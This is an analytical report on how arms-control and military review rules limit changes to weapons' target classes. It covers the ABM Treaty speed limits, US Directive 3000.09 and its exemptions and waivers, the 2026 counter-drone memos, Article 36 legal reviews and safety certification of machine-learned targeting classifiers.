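The speed calculated for 3,500 km is slightly above the agreed 5 km/s, but real missiles stop burning high above the ground. If the engine cuts out at an altitude of 100 km, the missile needs only about 5.0 km/s at that point. The American speed limit and the Russian range limit therefore correspond to almost the same missile. Russia's original pair of limits did not match, because a target at 3 km/s can fly only about 1,000 km.

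Having both limits was still useful, because a tester could fire a powerful missile steeply upwards so that it came down close by but fast enough to break the speed limit.

The line was easy to check because few missiles flew only slightly faster than it. Regional missiles flew at 5 km/s or less, and modern strategic missiles at about 7 km/s. A radar accurate to only half a kilometre a second would put nearly every test on the correct side. A country also could not disguise a strategic missile as a slow one, since a missile must reach about 7 km/s to coast 10,000 km. The speed gate on the hypothetical ship's gun had no such margin, because the enemy drone flew at 50 m/s and a light aircraft at 55 m/s.

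The gap had not always existed. The SS-N-5 reached only 3.5 km/s, but it could threaten cities because a submarine carried it close to the coast. By the 1990s both countries had retired their short-range submarine missiles, and the INF Treaty had removed their intermediate-range missiles on land. Earlier disarmament had therefore helped make the 1997 line workable. A new missile with a range of 4,500 km would have begun to fill the gap.

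The gap was also only between the speeds of the targets. An interceptor that can hit a missile at 5 km/s might still hit one at 7 km/s, although this is harder because the faster warhead covers its last 100 km in 14 seconds instead of 20. Russia had good reason to distrust a rule based only on demonstrated ability. The United States replied that no one could check compliance with any other kind of rule, and the SA-5 dispute suggests this was right.

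Graybeal had earlier defended the opposite approach. He thought that numerical limits on testing would encourage the Soviets to design around them, while general language left the Americans free to challenge anything suspicious. Vague rules have this advantage when the other side is testing. By the 1990s the Americans themselves wanted to test, and they needed to know in advance which tests would be allowed.

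### Why the agreements never took effect

Both statements were to enter into force with a memorandum naming Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty. Russia wanted the others included because some of the Soviet radars and the main ABM test range were on their territory. Clinton argued that the memorandum did not need the Senate's consent because it did not change the treaty's basic limits. Many senators disagreed, some because a vote would let them attack the whole treaty. They forced him to promise a vote by attaching the demand to an unrelated agreement on conventional forces in Europe.

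Clinton said he would submit the documents once Russia's parliament had approved START II, a treaty reducing strategic weapons. It did so in April 2000, but he left office the following January without submitting them. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* says he cited the need for defences against terrorists and "rogue states". Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* says the United States broke ground on a missile-defence site in Alaska a few days after leaving the treaty.

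### Did the limit work?

The case for the treaty is that in thirty years neither country is known to have turned an anti-aircraft system into a working defence against the other's strategic missiles. Graybeal told the senators in 1979 that he knew of no Soviet violation of the treaty itself. The treaty was not the only reason, since hitting a warhead is very difficult and an attacker can add decoys. But at least one suspicious activity, involving the SA-5, ended after a complaint.

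The most serious Soviet breach concerned a different clause. The treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards, but in the 1980s the Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988* records that American delegates went to a treaty review in 1988 with instructions to seek its removal. The Soviet Union later agreed to dismantle it. The building and its location were visible by satellite, so the argument did not depend on guessing what an existing weapon might do.

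Critics thought the treaty was unclear and too strict. In 1995, 22 Republican senators warned that detailed performance limits would turn it into an "ABM/TMD treaty", one that also restricted defences against regional, or "theatre", missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *How the ABM Treaty Obstructs Missile Defense* (2001) listed Article VI among the obstacles. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, complained that almost anything not based on the ground would be a violation if used "in an ABM mode", according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*.

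Much of this complaint is about Article V, which banned ABM systems at sea, in the air, in space and on mobile launchers, and about the ban on defending the whole country. Article VI did less to block useful weapons. The Clinton administration maintained that the 1997 terms would not impede any of its regional defences, though critics expected it to hold back some designs to avoid arguments with Russia. The terms would, however, have restricted the most capable interceptors. In 2020 an SM-3 hit a target resembling an intercontinental missile, in a test that the second statement would have forbidden. People who worry mainly about North Korean missiles will see that restriction as blocking a useful defence, whereas Russia would see the SM-3's new capability as the kind of upgrade Article VI was meant to prevent.

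### Applying the method to software

A test of a new target library can be easier to hide than a missile test. An army that wants its counter-drone turret to recognise lorries can train the software on recorded images and test it in a simulator, which produces no long flight for radar to follow and no telemetry to intercept. Soldiers would probably still want to see the gun hit a lorry before they trusted it, but they could do this in an afternoon at an ordinary firing range, where lorries attract no attention.

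Some target classes are physically distinct. A drone in flight and a person on the ground differ at least as clearly as a regional missile and a strategic one, so a rule against testing a turret on ground targets would at least be clear. Friendly and enemy drones of the same build have no such physical difference, and neither do farmers and infiltrators, so no limit on speed, size or height would separate them as the 1997 limit of 5 km/s separated regional missiles from strategic ones.

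The rule that one test is enough suits software better than it suited missiles. In 1997 it rested on the assumption that all missiles of one type can do much the same thing. Two turrets of the same model may hold different target libraries, but a technician can copy the wider library to the other turret in minutes. If one turret has passed a test against lorries, a cautious neighbour should assume that every turret of that model can engage them.

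A joint commission would need the least adaptation, because governments can ask each other about a software update as easily as about a radar. But they would lack the early evidence. The Americans complained about the SA-5 radar when, by their own account, an upgrade would still have needed much more testing and visible changes to other parts of the system. Outsiders may see no sign of a new target library until the weapon fires at something it previously would not have attacked.

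## The US directive on autonomous weapons and changes of target

Armed forces can inspect a new target library before loading it into their own weapons, so an approval rule inside a government can catch changes that a treaty partner would miss. The best-known rule of this kind is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 and a later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, reissued in January 2023. It sets design and testing standards for all autonomous weapons but does not ban them. Some also require senior review, meaning approval by top Pentagon officials.

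### Who approves a weapon, and when

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest published version of the directive, requires three officials to approve a weapon before formal development, which begins once engineers have a preliminary design. Three must approve it again before fielding, meaning before it is made available for operational use, even as a prototype. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering in the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

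In the first review, the officials look at the design and the plans. They check that commanders will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intends, and that how it chooses targets accounts for the risk to anything that is not a target. In the second review, they look at test results, training and a completed legal review. They also check that somebody will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, its data and its use.

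A modified weapon needs a new senior review, again at both points, if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, "intended target sets" or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The 2012 version of the directive had no such rule. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted that version, calls the addition "particularly consequential" in *NOTEWORTHY*, a clause-by-clause comparison of the two versions.

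On paper, this is an excellent rule against scope creep. It names a change of target class as a reason to send a weapon back to the people who approved it, and it also covers a replaced target library (a change of algorithm or target set) and a move to a new place (a change of environment). But the weapon goes back only if the change makes it substantially different and puts it "outside the scope of what was previously approved". An approval for "air and surface threats" covers almost anything that flies or floats, so a programme office that expects to add targets has good reason to ask for a broad approval at the start. The directive also gives no measure of "substantially", whereas the 1997 missile-defence agreements used a speed of 5 km/s to separate permitted from forbidden test targets.

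### How the exemption for defensive weapons grew

Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis would not normally need this review, because both versions of the directive exempt supervised defensive weapons, which go through the ordinary procurement process instead. The table compares the 2023 terms with those of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012).

| Condition | 2012 | 2023 | Effect on the exemption |
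|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A human supervises | An operator supervises | None |
| Targets | Anything except humans selected as targets | Materiel targets | Little or none |
| Installations | Static defence of manned installations | Static defence of installations with personnel, including by a networked weapon somewhere else | Wider |
| Crewed platforms | Onboard defence | Onboard defence, networked defence or both | Wider |
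| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not covered | Covered while deployed on operations | Wider |
| Kind of defence | Local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks | The same for installations and crewed platforms, but no such condition for uncrewed ones | Wider |

A saturation attack is one with so many missiles or drones that people cannot deal with them one at a time.

Scharre thinks the change to "materiel targets" did not change the substance of the directive, and he is probably right. Neither wording protects people inside the equipment. A speedboat, for example, is materiel, but a gun that destroys it will probably kill the crew.

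The other changes matter more. According to Scharre, the 2012 version kept a supervised weapon in the same place as the people it protected, so that someone could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Since 2023, a gun on a hill several miles away can defend a base without senior review. An uncrewed boat can also carry its own supervised defensive gun without the senior review that the 2012 version would have required. In either case, the person supervising may be far from the gun and can stop it only while the communications link works.

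The paragraph on uncrewed vehicles is also the loosest. It omits the words about local defence and time-critical attacks, and Scharre calls this omission interesting. Read literally, the paragraph could cover a weapon that destroys a boat well before the boat nears the protected vessel, as long as somebody can call this defence.

There are good reasons for most of these changes. Uncrewed boats need protection from attack, and a base may be easier to defend from a hill outside the fence. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, told reporters that the 2023 reissue was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). That description is fair for offensive weapons, or even understates the change, since the new rule on modifications made their review stricter. But the reissue made review looser for defensive weapons. The exemption is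 itself a class of approved uses, and the Pentagon enlarged it by rewriting a definition, without changing any weapon.

The directive has always exempted weapons that only engage targets selected by an operator, but in 2023 the Pentagon narrowed this exemption too. It now covers only weapons without any mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". If the US Army bought South Korea's Super aEgis II sentry gun, promising to keep its autonomous mode behind a password might not be enough to qualify. The Army would have to argue that it did not intend to use that mode.

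### A ship gun gains boats and drones

Suppose the Navy has a gun like Phalanx that it accepted as a defence against anti-ship missiles. An operator watches the gun and can stop it, and it was exempt from senior review. The Navy now wants it to fire automatically at attacking boats and drones as well. Four paragraphs of the 2023 directive are relevant to whether the change needs senior review.

The rule about changed target sets, in paragraph 1.2.c, applies only to weapons that officials "previously approved" in a senior review. This gun never had a senior review, so the rule does not cover it.

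Paragraph 4.1 separately covers modified weapons that have not been through senior review. Part (b) requires a review unless the intended use falls within the exemptions in paragraph 1.2.d. The gun remains exempt if the attacks are time-critical or come in large numbers, because boats and drones are materiel, the gun is still defending the crewed ship that carries it, and an operator still supervises it.

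Finally, paragraph 2.12.c makes the regional commanders responsible for ensuring that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval. The limit is again the exemptions, and the gun is still within them.

So no clause requires senior review, even though the gun's target class has tripled. The rule on changed target sets covers only weapons that were controversial enough to need senior review in the first place. An exempt weapon can be changed without senior review as long as it stays within the exemption.

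| Change to the gun | Senior review under the 2023 version? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adds drones attacking the ship | No | Materiel target, local defence |
| Adds boats attacking the ship | No, if the attack is time-critical or a saturation attack | Same |
| Adds swimmers | Yes | People are not materiel |
| Fires at boats moored in a harbour | Probably | It is not intercepting an attack |
| Runs where no operator can stop it | Yes | It is no longer operator-supervised |
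| Moves to an uncrewed vessel, to defend it | No, although the 2012 version required it | New exemption |

The ceiling does exclude the most worrying change, from equipment to people. The boats are the weakest part of the Navy's case, because a crew has minutes to respond to a fast boat but only seconds to respond to a missile, and the directive's glossary does not define "time-critical". A strict official could decide that a person has time to choose when facing a single speedboat, and that automatic fire at it therefore needs approval, while a lenient official could answer that a few minutes is short if the crew is also fighting missiles.

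Lawyers must still review an "intended acquisition, procurement, or modification" (paragraph 2.9.c), and testers must examine changes. Under paragraph 2.12.a, commanders must use a weapon in keeping with its design, testing, training and approval, so a captain could not use a missile-defence gun against boats if nobody had tested it against them.

The Pentagon must also keep a written record of why a weapon is exempt. Paragraph 2.2.b requires its purchasing rules to include this step before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compares it to adding a box for programme offices to tick, and thinks it will help stop weapons from being missed. The step should work well for a new gun, but is less certain to work for a new file in an old gun, because a software update may have no formal development stage and the Navy fielded the gun years ago. A working group of officials can advise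 on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when a service asks for advice.

### Retesting after a change

The 2012 directive required more testing for "any further changes" to a weapon after its first operational test, to make sure that critical safety features still worked. For software, this included a regression test, which repeats earlier checks to see whether new code has broken anything. The 2023 version loosens parts of this requirement. Changes now need "appropriate" testing as directed by DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, and testers can choose their methods. Scharre welcomes that flexibility because the technology is developing so quickly.

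Testers must also look for new "operating states", which the directive defines as variables that reflect the status of the system. A simple gun might have standby, searching, tracking and firing states. A table called the state transition matrix shows how the gun can move between them. If engineers add a separate mode for boats, the table gains a row and a column. Testers then have to find out how the gun behaves in the new state, and DOT&E may order a new operational test of the whole weapon.

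Lowering a speed gate from 150 to 40 m/s is harder to classify. The gun still passes from tracking to firing in the same way, but for many more objects. Engineers who treat the gate as part of the gun's status would call this a revised state, which needs its own tests, while those who list only the four modes would see no new state. The change would need some testing either way, but how much would depend partly on how the engineers had drawn up the table of states.

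The directive also requires monitoring to give confidence that a weapon will "continue to avoid unintended engagements", so a careful tester would fly a light aircraft past the gun in either case. That would reveal the main danger of the lower gate. But testers do not decide whether a gun accepted for use against missiles should be engaging slow aircraft. A gun that hits every drone and never fires on a light aircraft could pass all their tests without anyone having considered that question.

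The rule is stricter for weapons that learn in the field. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that changes to a system's operating state caused by machine learning would also require new testing. A gun that adjusted its target profile every night would need new tests after each adjustment, which in practice should keep such learning out of firing decisions.

### Anti-tamper rules and rapid reprogramming

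Both the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive require "appropriate" anti-tamper mechanisms, in proportion to the harm that could follow from an unintended engagement or from "unauthorized parties". The 2012 version refers to losing control of the weapon to such parties, and the 2023 version refers to their interference with it. An enemy who hacks a turret is unauthorised, but a Navy technician who loads a wider target library on orders is authorised, so a weapon can be very well protected against tampering and still have no protection against changes its owner makes.

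In 2023 the Pentagon added a requirement that works against keeping a weapon's target classes fixed. If a weapon uses AI, testers must confirm that its algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before a weapon in senior review is fielded, it must also be shown that technicians can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

If tightening a profile as broad as Patriot's was in 2003 takes a year, crews have to spend that year using a profile that their own side knows is dangerous. Making a weapon impossible to reprogram would keep its target class from changing, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting its mistakes.

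A technician who can remove light aircraft from a target library in an afternoon can add fishing boats to it just as quickly. The directive does not require the machine to treat the two kinds of update differently. It could have required, for example, that corrections load at once while additions need a second official's consent. Rapid reprogramming is compatible with a lock on the target class if the lock can distinguish corrections from additions, but making that distinction is a hard technical problem.

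A newer order probably rules out the manufacturer as a possible keyholder. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It instructs agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, or "materially modify" one without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier therefore must not add targets to a gun without that knowledge and approval. It may also be unable to keep a key that the Navy needs to add targets.

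### Waivers and what is known of reviews

The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review in an emergency. The 2012 version of the directive allowed this for an "urgent military operational need" if all three reviewing officials requested it, but the legal review could not be waived. The 2023 version changed "and" to "or" in the list of officials, and Scharre points out that one of them can now request a waiver alone. He says the clause is in effect "an escape clause from the approval process entirely".

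The waiver clause also no longer explicitly protects legal review. This may not matter much, because the waiver covers only the senior review requirements and the general duty to conduct legal reviews appears elsewhere in the directive, though the old wording was easier to follow.

*Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, which Congress has since passed as part of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, requires the Pentagon to report each waiver to the defence committees within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The law also applies to any directive that replaces 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service, an earlier act requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and another requires the Pentagon to explain any change to the directive within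 30 days.

These laws mostly follow the senior review, so they have the same gap. Adding boats to the ship gun's targets needs no waiver, so the Pentagon has none to report. The yearly reports might mention such a gun if the Pentagon counts it as a lethal autonomous weapon and Congress publishes what it receives.

Very little is public about how the review has worked. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). This could mean that the Pentagon had developed nothing outside the exemptions, or that it had waived the review.

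The Pentagon does not appear to have given a later figure. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that an official at a January 2023 briefing for campaign groups declined to comment "on individual weapons systems". It argued that the public needs more transparency to trust and monitor the review process. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing, or had developed, lethal autonomous weapons. Some reviews have perhaps taken place since 2019, given how many drones the Pentagon has bought, but outsiders cannot check whether it has ever sent a weapon back for review because its target set changed.

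Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association took a different view of the reissued directive, telling Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "meant to give a green light to commanders and project managers". With a clear procedure, they know what they must do to get a weapon approved, whereas the old ambiguity might have put them off. If he is right, a lack of reviews before 2023 may be partly due to programme managers avoiding anything that might need one.

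### The rewrite ordered in 2026

NSPM-11 also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and review it every year after that. Trump justified this by saying that previous administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, while competitors developed autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version, though it may have written one.

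People who want the directive revised disagree about what is wrong with it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. This would help with scope creep, because the target library is part of that software and changes to it would be harder to dismiss as maintenance. The full title of Tan (2026), *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, adds that they need an update. In October, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, another former Pentagon official, described autonomy as a spectrum in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. They complained that people use the same few terms for anything from a cruise missile to a machine that decides whom to kill.

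For target classes, the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon matters more than the argument over the word "autonomous". A weapon is semi-autonomous, and so exempt, if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Since 2023 the glossary has made clear that a particular flight of aircraft is such a group, but a general class of targets or a model of tank is not. A gun set to shoot any drone is therefore autonomous, even though a person chose drones as the target class.

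If the new version let a class count as a group, an operator who picked "drones" or "soldiers" from a menu would have selected the target. The gun would then be semi-autonomous in both cases, and the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is not limited to materiel. Changing a few words in the glossary could therefore remove the limit that now keeps people out of the exempt target classes. There is no public evidence that anyone in the Pentagon has proposed this, but the glossary is the first place to check when the new text appears.

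A week after Trump ordered the rewrite, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to its speed. In a letter asking Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for answers by 26 June, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that a host country might respond by closing its bases to American forces. An enemy who knew this could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. This objection is more practical than most in the debate, and it applies especially to defensive systems, because many of them are on allied soil.

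The Senate has been working on its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports on the committee stage. Horowitz and Kahn count dozens of pages of detailed provisions in the Senate's draft defence bill and attribute them to misunderstanding. A statute would at least be harder to change than a directive, which one official can reissue.

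### The counter-drone memos

While the rewrite was pending, Hegseth changed how the Pentagon approves counter-drone weapons, the category in which target classes are now growing fastest. He signed a memo on 28 September 2026, and the Pentagon released it on 2 October. Its summary, *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), includes these rules:

- The services will skip the safety review if an earlier one covered the same weapon, configuration and "use case", unless "a material change creates a new risk".
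- Lawyers will generally finish a required review within 10 days of getting the information they need.
- An official who refuses a request to use a counter-drone weapon must give reasons in writing and send them to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the body that coordinates the Pentagon's drone defences.
- If an official has not acted within 30 days, the person who made the request will notify Hegseth's office.

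Officials can also grant interim or conditional approvals when tests show a low or manageable risk. The memo does not change the existing rules on operational use or authorise anyone to break the law. The summary does not mention Directive 3000.09, so the directive's requirements for testing and legal review presumably still apply.

Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" of his counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, that told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The corrections removed the mention of a deputy general counsel who was to help coordinate reviews before fielding, and completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The footnote that Vincent describes lists no change to the 10-day period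 or the rule against repeated safety reviews.

The Pentagon argues that drones are already flying over American bases and that slow paperwork leaves the people there undefended. In the first version, Hegseth promised to "take down barriers so our warfighters can take down drones". In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), the task force's spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Adam Scher, described the approach as "treating administrative delay as risk". The risk of delay is hard to dispute, since a late approval can harm a base as well as a bad one can. If the Army has already reviewed a turret, the Air Force would probably find little by reviewing it again for the same job.

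Whether the memo weakens control over target classes depends on how "material change" is interpreted. A new target library should count as a new configuration, and shooting at boats instead of drones should count as a new use, but someone has to notice the change and identify it as material. An engineer who has lowered a speed gate can describe it as a minor adjustment that creates no new risk, and under the memo a reviewer who disagrees may have to defend the delay. The memo does not require an official who approves a weapon too readily to explain that decision, at least according to the published summary.

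It is also unclear whether moving a weapon to a new location requires a new safety review. A laser that is safe over a desert test range may not be safe in El Paso, where airliners land, even though its hardware and software are the same. If the services take "use case" to mean "shooting down drones", the earlier review would cover both places. The two laser incidents in Texas in February 2026 are a strong argument for reading the phrase more narrowly.

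Critics have concentrated on the directive, and the memos have drawn little public comment. In a letter sent before the memos, Gallego asked what would protect troops and civilians under any revision that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". Ten days may be ample for a lawyer to check that a known gun with a known library can lawfully shoot at drones. It is short for a machine-learned profile, because the lawyer first needs testers to find out what else would trigger it. But under the memo, the ten days begin only once that information has arrived. A careful lawyer could use that condition to insist on proper tests, though this would cause a delay that somebody will have to record.

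## Legal review and safety certification of modified weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires the 174 states that have ratified the Protocol to review new weapons. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether using the weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The United States reviews the legality of its weapons as a matter of policy. Giving an existing weapon a new target library raises the question of when a modified weapon counts as new.

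### What a weapons review asks

A reviewer first checks whether any treaty or customary rule bans this kind of weapon outright, as the Mine Ban Treaty bans anti-personnel mines. If none does, the reviewer applies general rules, such as the bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and on weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews recommends starting with a technical description that includes the types of target, so in a state that follows the guide, the target class is part of what the reviewer approves.

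The review covers only the weapon's normal or expected use, since people can misuse almost any weapon. This is reasonable, but it means that a reviewer who clears a gun for use against drones has no reason to consider its use against lorries. The reviewer can also attach conditions, which the armed forces then write into their rules of engagement.

The Protocol does not say who should conduct the legal review. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) states that a standing committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser may do it, if they know enough law. Most states with a formal procedure have put it under the defence ministry. Other parties to the Protocol can ask a state how its procedure works, but no state has to disclose its findings.

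Most parties may not be conducting reviews. An ICRC blog post says that 15 to 20 states are known to conduct them. *Keeping up with conflict*, a 2019 Australian article in The Strategist, gives a figure of fewer than 20, which Buchan repeats in 2026. The count is old and leaves out any state that reviews its weapons without telling anyone, so the real number may be higher. It also includes the United States, which never joined the Protocol.

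Article 36 requires a legal review, but Buchan points out that it does not require anyone to ask whether a weapon is wise, ethical or worth its cost. A reviewer can therefore stop an addition to a target class only if it is unlawful.

### Which updates count as modifications

The ICRC's 2006 guide calls for a review of any existing weapon whose function changes and any weapon that passed a review and "is subsequently modified". Read literally, the quoted phrase covers every update, even a spelling correction on the operator's screen. The ICRC's recent position paper on autonomous weapons uses a narrower test, under which states must review a weapon again if a modification alters its function or affects what it does. This specifically includes changes in how the weapon selects or engages targets.

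The ICRC can't bind states, and states have set their own thresholds for reviewing modified weapons. Buchan favours a "material change" test. He thinks an army need not review a drone again just because engineers have made it lighter to save fuel, but should review defensive software that someone has modified to attack enemy networks.

The difficult cases are between these two. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, two US Army officers, describe one in *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law centre at West Point. In the scenario, which lawyers and engineers discussed at a symposium in May 2025, an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and an autonomous weapon stops recognising the tanks. Technicians retrain the software, perhaps within hours. The target class is still tanks, but the target profile has changed and may now also match a farm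 trailer stacked with tyres.

| Test for a new review | Library adds light vehicles | Library retrained to recognise disguised tanks |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC: the change alters function or effects, including target selection | Yes | Probably |
| UK: any change in use or capability | Yes | Probably |
| US Army: soldiers substantially change the intended use or anticipated effects | Yes | Unclear |
| Buchan: material change | Yes | Unclear |

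All four tests can fairly be read as requiring another legal review for a new target class. They differ on whether retraining within a class, probably the more common kind of update, also requires one.

### A drone gun gains light vehicles

Suppose an army has a gun that defends a base against drones. A camera and a learned classifier pick out the targets, and an operator supervises. A reviewer cleared the gun for use against drones three years ago. Militias have since begun attacking bases from pick-up trucks with mounted machine guns. The army keeps the same hardware but orders a new target library that adds "light vehicles".

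Suppose an officer requests an update that lets the weapon target "light vehicles" but means armed pick-ups. The reviewer would begin with the intended use and should insist on the narrower description, because "light vehicles" includes every family car. Even "armed pick-ups" includes the local police's trucks if they are the same model with the same gun.

The ICRC guide says a reviewer should be able to order tests. For these weapons, the error rates from those tests need to be given separately for each kind of object. The figures below are invented.

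| Harmless object | Number tested | Wrongly classed as targets | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 6,000 | 12 | 0.2% |
| Cars and vans | 3,000 | 30 | 1% |
| Farm pick-ups carrying pipes or tools | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| Ambulances | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 9,250 | 66 | 0.7% |

The overall error rate of 0.7% is low mainly because of the birds. If 40 loaded farm pick-ups drive past the base each day, the gun will class about five of them as targets. The test also doesn't show that the error rate for ambulances is close to zero. If the true rate were almost 6%, testers would still see no mistakes in 50 ambulances about one time in twenty.

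The reviewer would then look for other civilian objects with similar profiles, such as a pick-up with a crane on the back or a television crew's van with a camera on its roof. The test set may include none of these, because the people who built it were thinking about militias.

Finally, the reviewer would ask what the operator can do. A pick-up at 50 km/h takes nearly a minute to cover 800 metres, which is long enough for someone to look at the picture. The ICRC argues that if a commander can feasibly use a weapon or method that lets a person step in and spare civilians, the law may require choosing it over an autonomous one. Sari concludes that the duty to verify a target continues until someone or something has identified the particular object. On that view, an officer who switches the gun on in the morning cannot have verified a truck that arrives in the afternoon.

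Reviewers would most likely approve the change with conditions. The gun would be allowed to fire automatically at drones, but for vehicles it could only alert the operator, who would decide whether to shoot. The target class would still have grown, but there would be a record of who agreed to it and on what terms.

The review depends on someone telling the reviewer about the change. If the programme office logs the library update as routine maintenance, the old approval stays on file and the rules of engagement still mention only drones. The ICRC guide suggests letting reviewers open a case on their own initiative, but they can hardly do so for an update they don't know about. The guide also calls for a new review when evidence emerges about how a weapon performs in operation, but for this gun that evidence might be the death of a farmer.

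### Safety certification

Safety engineers might catch the update even if the lawyers miss it. Separately from the legal review, they assess how the system could hurt someone by accident, how likely that is and who has agreed to accept the risk. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as reproduced by Scharre (2023), requires safety measures that follow Military Standard 882E, the US armed forces' system safety standard. Britain's counterpart, Defence Standard 00-056, calls for a "safety case", an argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use and environment.

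Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers list the hazards and rate each one by severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and probability, from improbable to frequent. "The gun fires at a civilian vehicle" is catastrophic because people could die. Suppose the drone gun could fire at vehicles automatically and the operator failed to stop one false engagement in a thousand. With five false targets a day, the gun would fire at a civilian vehicle about once every 200 days. That is a high risk, the standard's top level. Under Pentagon policy, only a more senior official can accept a higher risk.

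The standard also ranks the remedies from most to least preferred: removing the hazard by design, changing the design to reduce it, adding safety devices, adding warnings, and relying on procedures and training. A lawyer who writes "do not fire automatically at vehicles" into the rules of engagement is therefore using the lowest-ranked kind of remedy. Safety engineers would prefer software that cannot fire at a vehicle without the operator's command.

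Software gets extra scrutiny because engineers can't estimate its chance of failure from past breakdowns, as they can with a pump. MIL-STD-882E instead classifies software by how much control it has and how bad the result could be. Software that can cause a death with no one able to intervene goes in the most critical group. Engineers must analyse that software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth.

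A safety approval applies to one configuration, which is a list of the exact hardware, software versions and settings that the engineers examined. Anyone who wants to change an item on the list submits a request. Safety engineers assess the proposed change, testers repeat the tests it might affect, and the change, if approved, goes into a new list. In a well-run programme, a technician who loaded the light-vehicle library without a request would leave the gun outside its certified configuration, and an audit would show this.

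Safety certification can keep a weapon's target classes fixed only if the certificate covers the target library. Armed forces often have crews load threat data for each mission so that they can update it quickly. If the certificate covers "software version 4.2 with any approved library", a new library may need no safety assessment. The simplest remedy is to list the library's version and target classes on the certificate.

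### Why a learned classifier is harder to certify

Air-defence systems that can fire on their own generally use simple rules instead of AI, according to the ICRC. A rule such as "fire only at objects faster than 150 m/s" is easy to certify. An engineer can find it in the code, and testers can check it with objects moving slightly slower and slightly faster. Allowing for the radar's error, they then know that the weapon will not fire at any slower object, including aircraft they never tested.

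A classifier that separates armed pick-ups from farm trucks has no single boundary of this kind. It consists of a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusted during training, so an engineer can learn little from reading the code about which trucks it will pick out. Correctly classifying a red truck at noon is weak evidence that it will correctly classify a white one at dusk. A change that would hardly trouble a human observer can defeat the software, as in the example of the tanks with tyres.

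To show with 95% confidence that the classifier misidentifies fewer than one farm truck in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without an error. Driving the same ten trucks past the camera 300 times each on a sunny afternoon would not meet this requirement, because the results would mostly reflect those trucks and that afternoon's conditions. Testers would need another 3,000 trials for ambulances, and more for night, rain and dust if they wanted the same assurance in each condition.

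Adding a target class can also affect how a weapon recognises the existing ones. If the weapon uses fixed rules, engineers can add a rule for vehicles without changing the rule for drones. If it uses a single neural network, retraining it to recognise pick-up trucks may alter the weights that it uses to distinguish drones from birds, so testers have to repeat the drone and bird tests too.

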